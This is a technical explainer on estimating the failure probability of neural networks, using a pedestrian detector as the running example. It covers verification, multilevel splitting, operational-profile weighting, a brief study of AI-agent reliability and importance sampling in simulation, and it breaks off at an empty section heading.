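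The ranges are often wider than the values the neurons can actually take. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates over many layers, and the program may fail to prove a property that is true.

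Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. The most common type of neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it has two modes. If the permitted changes could put each of 19 neurons in either mode, there are up to 524,288 combinations, and 100 such neurons have up to about $10^{30}$. Good programs rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable for every network as networks grow.

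*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes the limits of verification at the time. One network that researchers could verify exactly had six inputs and a few dozen neurons, and predicted whether two cars would collide. Exact methods didn't scale to common image classifiers. A looser method by Wong and Kolter handled a small network for handwritten digits, with two image-processing layers followed by layers of 100 and 10 neurons, but it ran out of memory when Webb and colleagues allowed larger changes to the input. Verification tools have improved since 2018, so these sizes are out of date, but exact verification is still NP-hard.

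A proof of this kind is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, but it covers only one image and one set of changes. Proofs for 1,000 recorded pedestrians don't extend to a pedestrian who wasn't recorded, and a proof about small changes in brightness doesn't cover fog. If the network mislabels the original image, the program can prove that the wrong label stays the same under those changes.

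### One image, two answers

Worst-case robustness asks whether every permitted variant of an image keeps the correct label. With $I[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, the measure is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x,\gamma) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} I\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Here $f(x+\delta)$ is the network's label for the changed image. Probabilistic robustness replaces the minimum with an average over changes drawn from a stated distribution $D$:

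$$PR(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\big(I\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\big)$$

If a network misses a pedestrian in one of every million noisy variants of an image, its worst-case robustness is 0, or "not robust", and its probabilistic robustness is 0.999999. A second network that misses the pedestrian in half of the variants also has a worst-case robustness of 0, but its probabilistic robustness is only 0.5. The worst-case measure doesn't show that the first network is far safer in random noise, though the two may be equally bad against an attacker.

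Webb and colleagues introduced this approach using the opposite quantity, the probability of a violation, which is 0.000001 for the first network. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification (2019)* points out that this probability contains more information than verification's answer. It is 0 if no failing variant exists; otherwise, it is the chance that a random change produces one.

The definitions in use differ, and the difference matters for safety. In Zhao's guide, a variant counts as a success if it gets the same label as the original image, whereas the PRBench formula used above requires the label to be correct. For any image of a pedestrian, the classifier that always answers "dog" scores 1 under Zhao's definition but 0 under the PRBench formula.

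The result also depends on the distribution from which the variants are drawn. A figure of 0.999999 under random pixel noise does not measure robustness to rotation, blur or fog, and stronger noise can change the figure for the same image. The figure describes variants of a single image, so it is not the reliability of the detector.

### Finding a one-in-a-million variant

Drawing random variants and counting the failures gives an estimate of probabilistic robustness, but this is slow when failures are rare. If one variant in a million fails, a test of 10,000 variants has about a 1% chance of including a failure. By the rule of three, showing that the failure probability is below one in a million takes three million variants without a failure. At ten variants a second, that is three and a half days for a single image. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within about 10% takes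 around 100 million variants.

Webb and colleagues adapted an older technique from physics, multilevel splitting. It makes use of the fact that some correct answers are closer to being wrong than others. Before a network chooses a label it gives each class a score $z$, and the algorithm calculates

$$s(x) = \max_{c \ne y}\,\big(z_c(x) - z_y(x)\big)$$

This is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. If *pedestrian* scores 7 and the runner-up, *traffic cone*, scores 3, then $s = -4$. The network fails when $s$ reaches 0. The algorithm approaches 0 in stages, using the settings of their main experiment as an example:

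1. Draw 10,000 random variants of the image and calculate $s$ for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 variants with the highest $s$, those closest to failure. The lowest value among them becomes the first level, say −3.1. About a tenth of all variants reach that level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Give each copy a series of 1,000 small random changes, and undo any change that would take it below the level or outside the permitted limit. The copies spread out and become a fresh sample of variants above −3.1. (For distributions that aren't uniform, the algorithm also rejects some moves towards less likely variants.)
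5. Repeat from step 2 with the new sample. The next level might be −2.4, then −1.8, and so on.
6. When the level reaches 0, calculate the share of the current sample that fails, and multiply it by the shares from all earlier rounds.

The multiplication works because a variant can reach a level only if it is also above all the lower ones. With levels $L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K$, where $L_0$ is minus infinity and $L_K = 0$, the probability of failure is

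$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

If the share is one tenth in each of six rounds, the result is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The algorithm never has to estimate a probability smaller than about a tenth. It also produces failing images that engineers can inspect.

If the network has no failing variants, the level may never reach 0 and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product drops below a chosen minimum, and report the probability as zero. This zero is an estimate rather than a proof. A positive result comes with a failing image, which proves that the network can fail.

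Splitting saves fewer images than it may seem to at one in a million, because the network must also examine images for the small random changes in step 4. The table compares the approximate number of images each method needs for a random error of about 10%. For splitting, it assumes the settings above and a perfectly fresh sample from step 4, which together give an error between 5% and about 10%.

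| Probability of failure | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 100 thousand | 20 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 50 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 80 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 trillion | 110 million |

Each time failures become another 1,000 times rarer, plain sampling needs 1,000 times as much computation, but splitting needs only three more rounds. *SCARCE (2026)* gives the same comparison for subset simulation, a close relative of splitting from structural engineering, whose computation grows in proportion to $\log(1/P)$ instead of $1/P$. Using a shorter series of changes in step 4 also reduces computation. On the small collision network, Webb and colleagues got much the same results with 100 changes as with 1,000, which would divide the figures in the splitting column by ten, but colour photographs needed longer series.

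### How well splitting works

Webb and colleagues first tried the algorithm on the collision network, for which exact verification had already settled 500 properties, finding counterexamples to 172 and ruling them out for the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion samples per property missed 8 of the 172, the ones where failures were rarest. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

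They also ran the method on an image classifier with about two million parameters, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. The results agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two methods. For much rarer failures in a network of that size, there was no independent result to check against.

Another experiment shows that a probability can reveal more than a yes-or-no result. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was given extra training to resist changes of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It was already mostly robust to changes of that size. The training made it more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but after about 20 passes through the data it started to become less robust to changes of up to 0.3. A certificate covering only changes of up to 0.1 would not have revealed this.

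Splitting can also miss a kind of failure without any warning. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian when noise blurs the outline of the legs or darkens the face. If the samples that survive the early rounds all have blurred legs, the later rounds will explore only that kind of failure, and the estimate will leave out the other. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes this problem for subset simulation and proposes choosing the levels so that samples survive in several directions. Repeating the run from different starting samples may reveal the problem, but if one kind of failure is hard to reach, every run may miss it.

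The method isn't designed for adversarial settings. Webb and colleagues note that counterexamples may occupy such a small part of the permitted set that the algorithm stops before finding them, while an attack could find one directly. A network can therefore have high probabilistic robustness and still be easy to fool on purpose.

### Newer estimators and training methods

Zhao's guide covers 15 papers published since 2019 on estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures. Some methods, such as splitting, need only the network's outputs. A 2021 version of splitting replaces Webb's procedure with a more efficient one that discards samples one by one. Other methods use information from inside the network. One from 2023, which Zhao describes as highly efficient, uses gradients, as attacks do, to guide the random changes towards failure. Some methods calculate a guaranteed bound instead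 of an estimate, by enclosing the network's output between two simpler functions.

Two of the papers go beyond pixel noise to cover changes such as rotation and shifts in position, which may be the most useful extension for the pedestrian detector. But none of the methods in Zhao's list was tested on object detection. Almost all the work is on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, whereas a detector must also locate the person. There was also no standard benchmark for comparing the estimators when Zhao wrote the guide.

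In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 ways of training a network, using 229 models trained on seven image datasets. In most cases, training on adversarial examples improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed specifically for probabilistic robustness did. However, it also led to lower accuracy on unaltered images and a larger gap between results on training data and new data. The specialised methods kept accuracy higher but gave less protection against attacks. A developer who expects fog and sensor noise but no attackers may reasonably prefer these methods.

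*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proposes a compromise that trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Each example's weight is proportional to $e^{-c\,\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. With $c = 1$, if two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%. The paper reports that this consistently improves probabilistic robustness in its experiments, and that adding the same weighting to ordinary PGD training can also help.

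### Faults and rephrased instructions for AI agents

The same kinds of test work for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools such as a web browser or a booking system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the study used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

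The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions, and then under three kinds of change:

- **Faults:** a fifth of tool calls ran into a problem such as a timeout, a server error or a lost connection.
- **Environment:** the tools returned the same information in another format, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or under renamed fields.
- **Instructions:** another model rewrote each request in five ways with the same meaning, including the typos and abbreviations of real users.

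For each change, the robustness score is accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and environment changes. Rephrased instructions lowered scores more, especially on GAIA, where several models did markedly worse. The researchers suggest that an agent has few ways to act on a misreading in an airline booking system, but on the open web it may start the wrong search and never recover.

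The good results for faults need some caution because, in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent learns of the problem. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 10%, of the faults reach the agent. With faults injected into 20% of calls, the agent therefore encounters a lasting fault in about 2% of its calls and has a 65% chance of encountering none in 20 calls.

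Rabanser and colleagues calculated an overall reliability score by combining robustness with consistency between runs and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately, but they still often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

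Part of the difference may be because two of the three robustness scores were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to rise. This doesn't explain the low consistency, which had plenty of room to rise but improved little.

### Why the agent scores are not failure rates

The robustness score measures how much faults change an agent's task completion rate, not how high that rate is. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks both with and without faults gets a perfect score of 1. An agent that drops from 90% without faults to 81% with them scores 0.9, even though it completes a far larger share of its tasks.

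Consistency is scored in a similar way. The score for each task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04. Both fail 40% of the time, but the first is easier to manage because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The score is meant to capture this difference, but an agent that fails every task also scores 1.

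A failure rate would also need an operational profile. The researchers chose to inject faults into 20% of calls, and nothing suggests that real tools fail that often or in those proportions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure reliability in the classical sense. They argue that agents lack an agreed definition of failure, a fixed distribution of tasks and a stated set of operating conditions, and they offer their scores as a workable interim substitute.

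This is easier for the pedestrian detector, since engineers can define a missed pedestrian, list the conditions in which the car may drive, and count how often people step into its path. But the sample sizes in the agent study would be far too small to test the detector. Even if an agent succeeded in all 130 runs on τ-bench, and the runs were independent, the rule of three would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 43, whereas the detector's limit is 1 in 100,000.

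## Turning robustness results into a failure probability

A robustness test yields an error rate for small changes to one image, or for one condition such as fog. To work out how often the system will fail in use, engineers have to combine many such error rates, weighting each by how often the system meets inputs of that kind. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this for classifiers. Calculating the weighted sum is simple, but it is much harder to find the weights and to know the right answers for unlabelled inputs.

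### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao and colleagues explain the method with a public challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green signals. A network learns to tell the classes apart, and the assessor has to estimate how likely it is to get the next point wrong. The method has five steps:

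1. Divide the square into cells. The smallest distance between two points of different colours was 0.004013, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often real use falls in each cell. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill on every recorded point and adds the hills together. The height in the middle of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's share of use.
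3. Fix the correct label of each cell. A cell with labelled points takes their label. In an empty cell, the network classifies random points and its majority answer counts as correct. A cell with points of both colours gets an error rate of 1.
4. Estimate how often the network errs inside each cell, by random sampling or, where errors are rare, by multilevel splitting.
5. Multiply each cell's share of use by its error rate, and add up the products.

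In symbols,

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the probability of misclassification per input, $m$ is the number of cells, $Op_i$ is the share of use that falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate inside it.

The cells have to be smaller than the distance between differently labelled inputs, or step 3 fails. Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate (for an image, in any one pixel). If the closest red and green points are 0.004013 apart, a cell with sides of 0.004 can't contain both, so one labelled point gives the correct label for the whole cell. A larger cell could contain both colours, and then nobody could tell which answers between the two points were wrong. In image datasets, differently labelled images seem to be far enough apart. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that half the distance between them is usually three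 to seven times as large as the changes that robustness researchers test.

That finding may not carry over to the pedestrian detector. When someone steps out from behind a parked van, the camera can record anything from part of a sleeve to a whole person, so there is no clear gap between the last image without a pedestrian and the first image with one. The measured distance can also shrink, but never grow, as new data is collected, so assessors have to keep checking it and may have to redraw the cells.

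### A worked example

Suppose the pedestrian detector meets people in three conditions, and engineers have measured how often it misses a person in each. Treating each condition as one large cell gives:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses per encounter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | $10^{-6}$ | $0.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Rain | 0.09 | $10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
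| Low sun | 0.01 | $10^{-2}$ | $100 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Total | 1.00 | | about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The detector misses about 1 pedestrian in 9,100, eleven times the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000. Low sun accounts for 90% of the misses but only 1% of encounters. Eliminating every miss in clear daylight would reduce the total by less than 1%.

The total is also sensitive to the shares. If low sun makes up 5% of encounters instead of 1%, and clear daylight 86%, the total rises to about $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$, or 1 in 2,000, even though the network has not changed. A car maker could cause such an increase by selling the car in a place where more people drive towards the setting sun.

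### How uncertain the total is

The shares and the error rates are both estimates, so the total has a variance. If the estimates are all independent, it is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(e_i^2 t_i^2 + u_i^2 s_i^2 + s_i^2 t_i^2\right)$$

where $u_i$ is the estimated share of use of cell $i$, with standard error $t_i$, and $e_i$ is the estimated error rate inside it, with standard error $s_i$. If $\hat{\lambda}$ is the estimated total, an upper bound with confidence $1-\alpha$ is then

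$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} = \hat{\lambda} + z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma$$

with $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.96$ for 97.5% confidence. The bound treats the error in the total as normally distributed.

In the example, suppose engineers have watched 1,100 encounters and estimate that 1% occur in low sun, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. They have also run 2,500 tests in low sun and estimate a miss rate of 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If we ignore the uncertainty about the other two conditions, the variance is about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the upper bound is $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Uncertainty about the share of low sun contributes more than twice as much to the variance as uncertainty about the miss rate, so the team would gain more from watching traffic than from running further tests.

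### Results for points, digits and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Siemens challenge, two artificial sets of points, and the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Test error is the share of points or images not seen in training that the network classifies wrongly.

| Data | Test error | Average error rate of all tested cells | Estimated failure probability |
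|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens challenge, the estimate is higher than the plain average over cells because most mistakes occur near the border between the colours, where points are also most common. For both image collections, the estimate is higher than the test error. The networks classify most original images correctly but make more mistakes on slightly altered versions, which an ordinary accuracy test leaves out.

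The estimate for the Siemens challenge is harder to accept. The estimated failure probability is 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, yet the test error is 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues take the low error rate inside the cells as a sign that the network is robust. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, so it should roughly agree with their estimate.

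Chance could explain some of the gap if the test set was small. The labelling of empty cells probably contributes too. If the network gets an empty cell entirely wrong, its majority answer still counts as correct, and the cell enters the sum with an error rate of zero. This would also explain why the test error is almost ten times the estimate with sparse points, where more cells are likely to be empty, but only one and a half times with dense points.

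The narrow bound also depends on the assumption of independence. The same recorded points determine the estimated shares of many neighbouring cells, so these estimates tend to be too high or too low together. If the errors in all 62,500 cells had the same sign, the standard error could be up to $\sqrt{62{,}500} = 250$ times as large. The upper bound would then be about 0.69%, still well below the test error. (The published table labels the spread of 0.000004 a variance, but the published bounds follow only if it is a standard error.) Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and that they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

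### Too many cells to test

Images have too many cells to test them all, so Zhao and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. It reduced each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph to 16. They estimated the operational profile over these compressed versions, picked the cells with the largest shares of use, and measured error rates on variants of the full-size images. This took 0.43 seconds per cell for 170,000 cells of digits and 6.74 seconds per cell for 23,000 cells of photographs, or about 20 and 43 hours if they tested one cell at a time. They gave no upper bounds for the images because their splitting method did not provide a variance.

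Dong and colleagues extended the method in 2022. Instead of testing the most common cells, they drew a random sample of $k$ regions around recorded images and took a weighted average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_k e_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $e_i$ is the estimated error rate in region $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the region's estimated share of use. This version does give an upper bound, but the bound accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling regions, not for errors in $w_i$ or $e_i$.

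The new estimate for a normally trained MNIST network was 0.047%, about 77 times lower than the previous year's 3.7%, although the test error was 2.35% in both papers. For CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 23.4% to 31.5%. The MNIST network would meet a limit of 1 error in 1,000 under the new estimate but not under the old one.

The weights may be part of the problem. If the recorded images already follow the operational profile, common kinds of image appear more often in the sample and the formula also gives each of them more weight, so they count twice. If the three conditions above cover equally large parts of the input space, this would square each condition's share of the weight. Low sun would fall from 1% of the total weight to about 0.01%, and the estimate would be $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The weights are appropriate if the images are spread evenly over the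 input space, but then the data don't represent real use.

### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two vehicles. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and then docks by itself. Their hazard analysis showed that if the vehicle mistakes one object for another, it may navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment or hit it. A fault tree connected this mistake to the loss of a safe distance. To set a limit for that event, they suggested comparing the vehicle with human divers and operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but warned that there may be too few records of human failures at this work.

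The vehicle's network had to recognise six objects in images of 196,608 numbers each, which an autoencoder compressed to 8. The estimated failure probability stabilised as the number of sampled regions grew, and adversarial training lowered it. However, the network's average precision on unaltered test images fell from 91.7 to 85.4 out of 100, and from 91.1 to 71.5 for the docking cage.

The second vehicle was a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced average precision from 98.8 to 80.1, and from 99.0 to 52.0 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues found that the training may have made the network less reliable because the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness, so a team that looked only at robustness scores could have chosen the wrong network.

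They checked the calculation on a much smaller model, a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. The tree has only 11 inputs, so they could compare the method with 100,000 plain random samples, and the two estimates were about the same. This agreement supports the calculation, but it doesn't test the compression of images, which the tree doesn't need.

The vehicle studies cover only part of what an object detector does. A detector also has to locate the object, follow it from image to image and do all this in time. Dong and colleagues leave these functions to future work, so a correct answer that comes too late for braking would count as a success.

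Their safety argument does address clustered errors, by counting only one input per object, the image in which the object first becomes large enough to recognise. This makes successive inputs closer to independent. For the pedestrian detector, it would turn about forty related images into a single trial. But this method would record a failure if the network missed a pedestrian in the first image and found them in the next, and a success if it found them in the first image and then lost them.

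### Labels, noise and representative data

The rule for empty cells is the most worrying assumption for a safety assessment. It requires the network to do better than random guessing in every cell, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. Suppose again that the training images contain nobody in a long dark coat, and that the network mistakes such people for part of the background. The cells with these people have no labelled images, so the method treats the network's majority answer, "no pedestrian", as correct. The estimated error rate is then close to zero, and the method misses the fault. To avoid this, people have to label at least a sample of images from the empty cells.

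Zhao and colleagues also assume that inputs are spread uniformly within a cell. This is plausible for sensor noise, which changes pixels more or less independently. It is less plausible for a change in the light, which affects many pixels together, or for wet asphalt, which adds reflections in particular places. The assumption matters a great deal for CIFAR-10, where adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability from 31.5% to 9.7% but raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. Whether the retrained network is better depends on how much real photographs vary in the way the test noise does, which neither figure measures.

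The last assumption is that the data represent real use. Training data usually don't, because developers balance them so that the network learns rare classes as well as common ones. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting this with records from similar products, simulated data and expert judgement, or estimating the operational profile from live data and watching for sudden changes. Estimating the profile doesn't require labelled images, so it takes less work than estimating the error rates. A fleet of cars could collect the images with the detector switched on but unable to apply the brakes.

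Even with representative data, the estimated profile can be too coarse. In the Siemens challenge, the hills had a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so the estimate couldn't show a narrow peak or gap in use. For images, the profile also depends on which details compression keeps. Dong and colleagues observed that their autoencoder kept the main features of objects and blurred the background, so a distant pedestrian who takes up a few dozen pixels might be lost too.

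### The limit set by untested cells

Since nobody can test every cell, Zhao and colleagues propose testing the most common ones until they cover, say, 99% of use. For the rest, the assessor can assume either that the network always fails or that it fails as often as in the tested cells. If $C$ is the share of use that the tests cover, the cautious choice gives

$$\lambda \le \sum_{\text{tested}} Op_i\,\lambda_i + (1-C)$$

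With 99% coverage, the last term alone is 0.01, so the tests cannot support a claim below 1 failure in 100, even if the network never fails in any tested cell. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would need tests that cover more than 99.999% of use.

The less cautious choice can greatly underestimate the failure probability. Suppose the team in the worked example tests clear daylight and rain but not low sun. Its tests cover 99% of encounters, and the average miss rate in them is $10^{-5}$. If the team assumes the same rate for the remaining 1%, it will conclude that the detector exactly meets its limit of 1 in 100,000, when the detector actually misses eleven times as many people. Inputs are often missing from tests because they are rare or hard to record, and a network is likely to do worse on such inputs than on average.

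The team must also show that its coverage is as high as it claims. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 consecutive encounters, all in tested cells, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters fall in untested cells. The direct test needs just as many encounters, but these are easier to check because the team only has to identify which cell each one belongs to and doesn't need to know whether the detector got it right.

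The version by Dong and colleagues samples only regions around recorded images and has no term for untested inputs, so it gives no weight to inputs unlike those images. They acknowledge that this choice of regions can bias the result. If an assessor used the estimate as the prior in a Bayesian analysis of road tests, one of the uses Zhao and colleagues have in mind, the bias would carry into that analysis.

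### Modelling conditions instead of pixels

One response is to describe the operational profile in terms people can check, such as weather and time of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from the German company ITPower Solutions, does this for automatic trains. The model lists what a train can encounter, such as track, signals and weather, and divides each property into classes. Wind, for example, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. Each combination of classes, called a cell, has a probability.

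Ten properties with four classes each make more than a million combinations, too many to assign probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock asks only for the frequency of each class on its own, which a weather service or railway institute may know, and for simple rules about how properties depend on one another. One rule could be that snow never falls in warm weather, and another that temperature follows a given curve over the day. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of all combinations so that they match the separate class frequencies and stay as close as possible to the rules.

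The probabilities of rare combinations therefore depend heavily on the rules. Suppose dusk and rain each occur in 10% of pedestrian encounters. Rain at dusk makes up 1% of encounters if the two are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and 0% if they never do. In the worked example, raising the worst condition's share from 1% to 5% increased the total almost fivefold, so testers should measure the share of any combination they expect to be dangerous.

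Wiesbrock also says testers should keep dividing the conditions into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. He admits that testers can rarely achieve this in practice, but argues that even a rough model is better than none. If "low sun" includes both a pedestrian in front of the sun and one lit from behind the car, the class probably needs to be split.

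Testers can use the model to draw new tests in realistic proportions or to reuse old results. To reuse old results, they sort the tests into the model's classes and weight each test by its class's share of real use divided by that class's share of the tests. If low sun appears in a third of the old tests but only 1% of encounters, each low-sun test gets a weight of 0.03. Weighting can't help with classes that have no tests.

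A system can have an acceptable average failure rate and still be unsafe for one group of people. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may fail to detect a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It fails to detect people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 1 in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. He therefore proposes testing each group separately against the limit.

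A better profile does not reduce the number of tests much. By one of Wiesbrock's formulas, a detector whose true miss rate is half the permitted 1 in 100,000 needs about 3.2 million randomly drawn encounters to show that it meets the limit, with a 5% chance of a wrong verdict in either direction. He expects most of these tests to be simulated. A research project has used a rough version of the approach for an object detector on trains, but the approach has not yet been tested in detail on a specific AI system or compared with conventional methods.

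### A version for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to language models in HIP-LLM, a method from November 2025. Its cells are kinds of task. For example, Python and C++ programming might be two subdomains of a coding domain, with law as a separate domain. The method weights each subdomain's success rate by how often people use that subdomain and adds the results, then does the same for the domains. The weights can be fixed numbers or, if future use is uncertain, probability distributions. Unlike the method of Zhao and colleagues, HIP-LLM uses only results on whole tasks and does not test variants around each one.

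They report both the failure probability and the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For the detector in the worked example, the chance of no misses in 10,000 independent encounters is about 33%. It falls to 0.6% with the larger share of low sun.

HIP-LLM drops the assumption that all cells are independent. It still treats domains as independent, but results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain. This helps when a subdomain has few tests, though it can also make a bad result look better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 2 of 100 pedestrians in low sun, and the model's shared expectation for all conditions is 1 miss in 1,000, weighted as if it came from 1,000 encounters. The estimate for low sun is then $(1+2)/(1{,}000+100)$, or 0.27%, instead of the 2% observed in tests. That would be reasonable if low sun were much like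 the other conditions, but the detector may fail in low sun for a reason that doesn't apply to them.

The method also starts from a range of prior beliefs and reports a range of results. In a simplified version with a single condition, suppose assessors can't agree whether to expect 1 miss in 1,000 encounters or 1 in 10,000, and give each belief the weight of 1,000 encounters. After 99,000 encounters without a miss, the estimates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They will differ by a factor of ten until the detector misses someone.

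## Searching for rare failures in simulation

The weighted sums in the last section require a miss rate for every condition, including those that occur too rarely on the road to measure the rate there. A simulator can produce these conditions on demand. It can also test the whole car instead of the network alone, which matters because a missed detection does harm only if the car then fails to stop.

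### From images to scenarios

If the detector in the car from the time-budget example misses a pedestrian in five consecutive images, the car reacts half a second late. At 50 km/h, the car still stops about 3 metres short if the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. If they step out 20 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 38 km/h. A test on single images counts five errors in both cases.

Scenario-based testing describes a whole situation by a set of parameters and looks at how it ends. In one track test from the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, a dummy pedestrian crosses the car's path at a right angle and a constant 5 km/h. The test starts at least four seconds before a possible collision, and testers time the crossing so that a car that didn't brake would hit the dummy with the middle of its front, give or take 20 centimetres. They then vary the pedestrian's size, speed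 and angle of crossing. At intersections they can also vary the visibility, for example by testing at night.

A simulator can run thousands of such variations. It places the car and the pedestrian at their starting points, then repeats a cycle: draw the camera image, run the detector and the braking software on it, calculate the car's new speed, and move the car and the pedestrian to their positions a tenth of a second later. Braking in one cycle changes the image in the next, which a fixed set of pictures can't show. The run ends when the car hits the pedestrian, stops or drives past, and the simulator records the impact speed or, if there was no collision, the smallest distance between the two.

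Six parameters with ten values each give a million scenarios, which would take almost four months to simulate at ten seconds each. VVM (2023), a German research project on testing automated driving, cites the need to reduce an unlimited parameter space as a main reason for moving tests into simulation. A common shortcut is to test a small set of scenarios that includes every pair of values for any two parameters. Wiesbrock objects that such a set ignores how often each situation occurs, and SMIRK's regular grid has the same weakness.

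### Importance sampling

Testers could instead draw scenarios at random in their real proportions, but then nearly every run would end safely. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. If $P(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

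where the $n$ scenarios come from $q$, and $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in a failure and 0 if it didn't. The fraction is the same weight that Wiesbrock uses to reuse old tests, but here the testers choose $q$ in advance.

The three conditions from the worked example can show the gain. Their true total was about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ misses per encounter. A team that simulates 10,000 encounters in each condition might get these results:

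| Condition | Share on the road | Share of tests | Weight | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 1/3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.03 | 100 | 3.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1 | | 101 | 3.27 |

Dividing 3.27 by 30,000 gives $1.09 \times 10^{-4}$, with a standard error of about 15%. Drawing encounters in their real proportions would take roughly 420,000 runs to reach the same precision.

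### A precise estimate that is wrong

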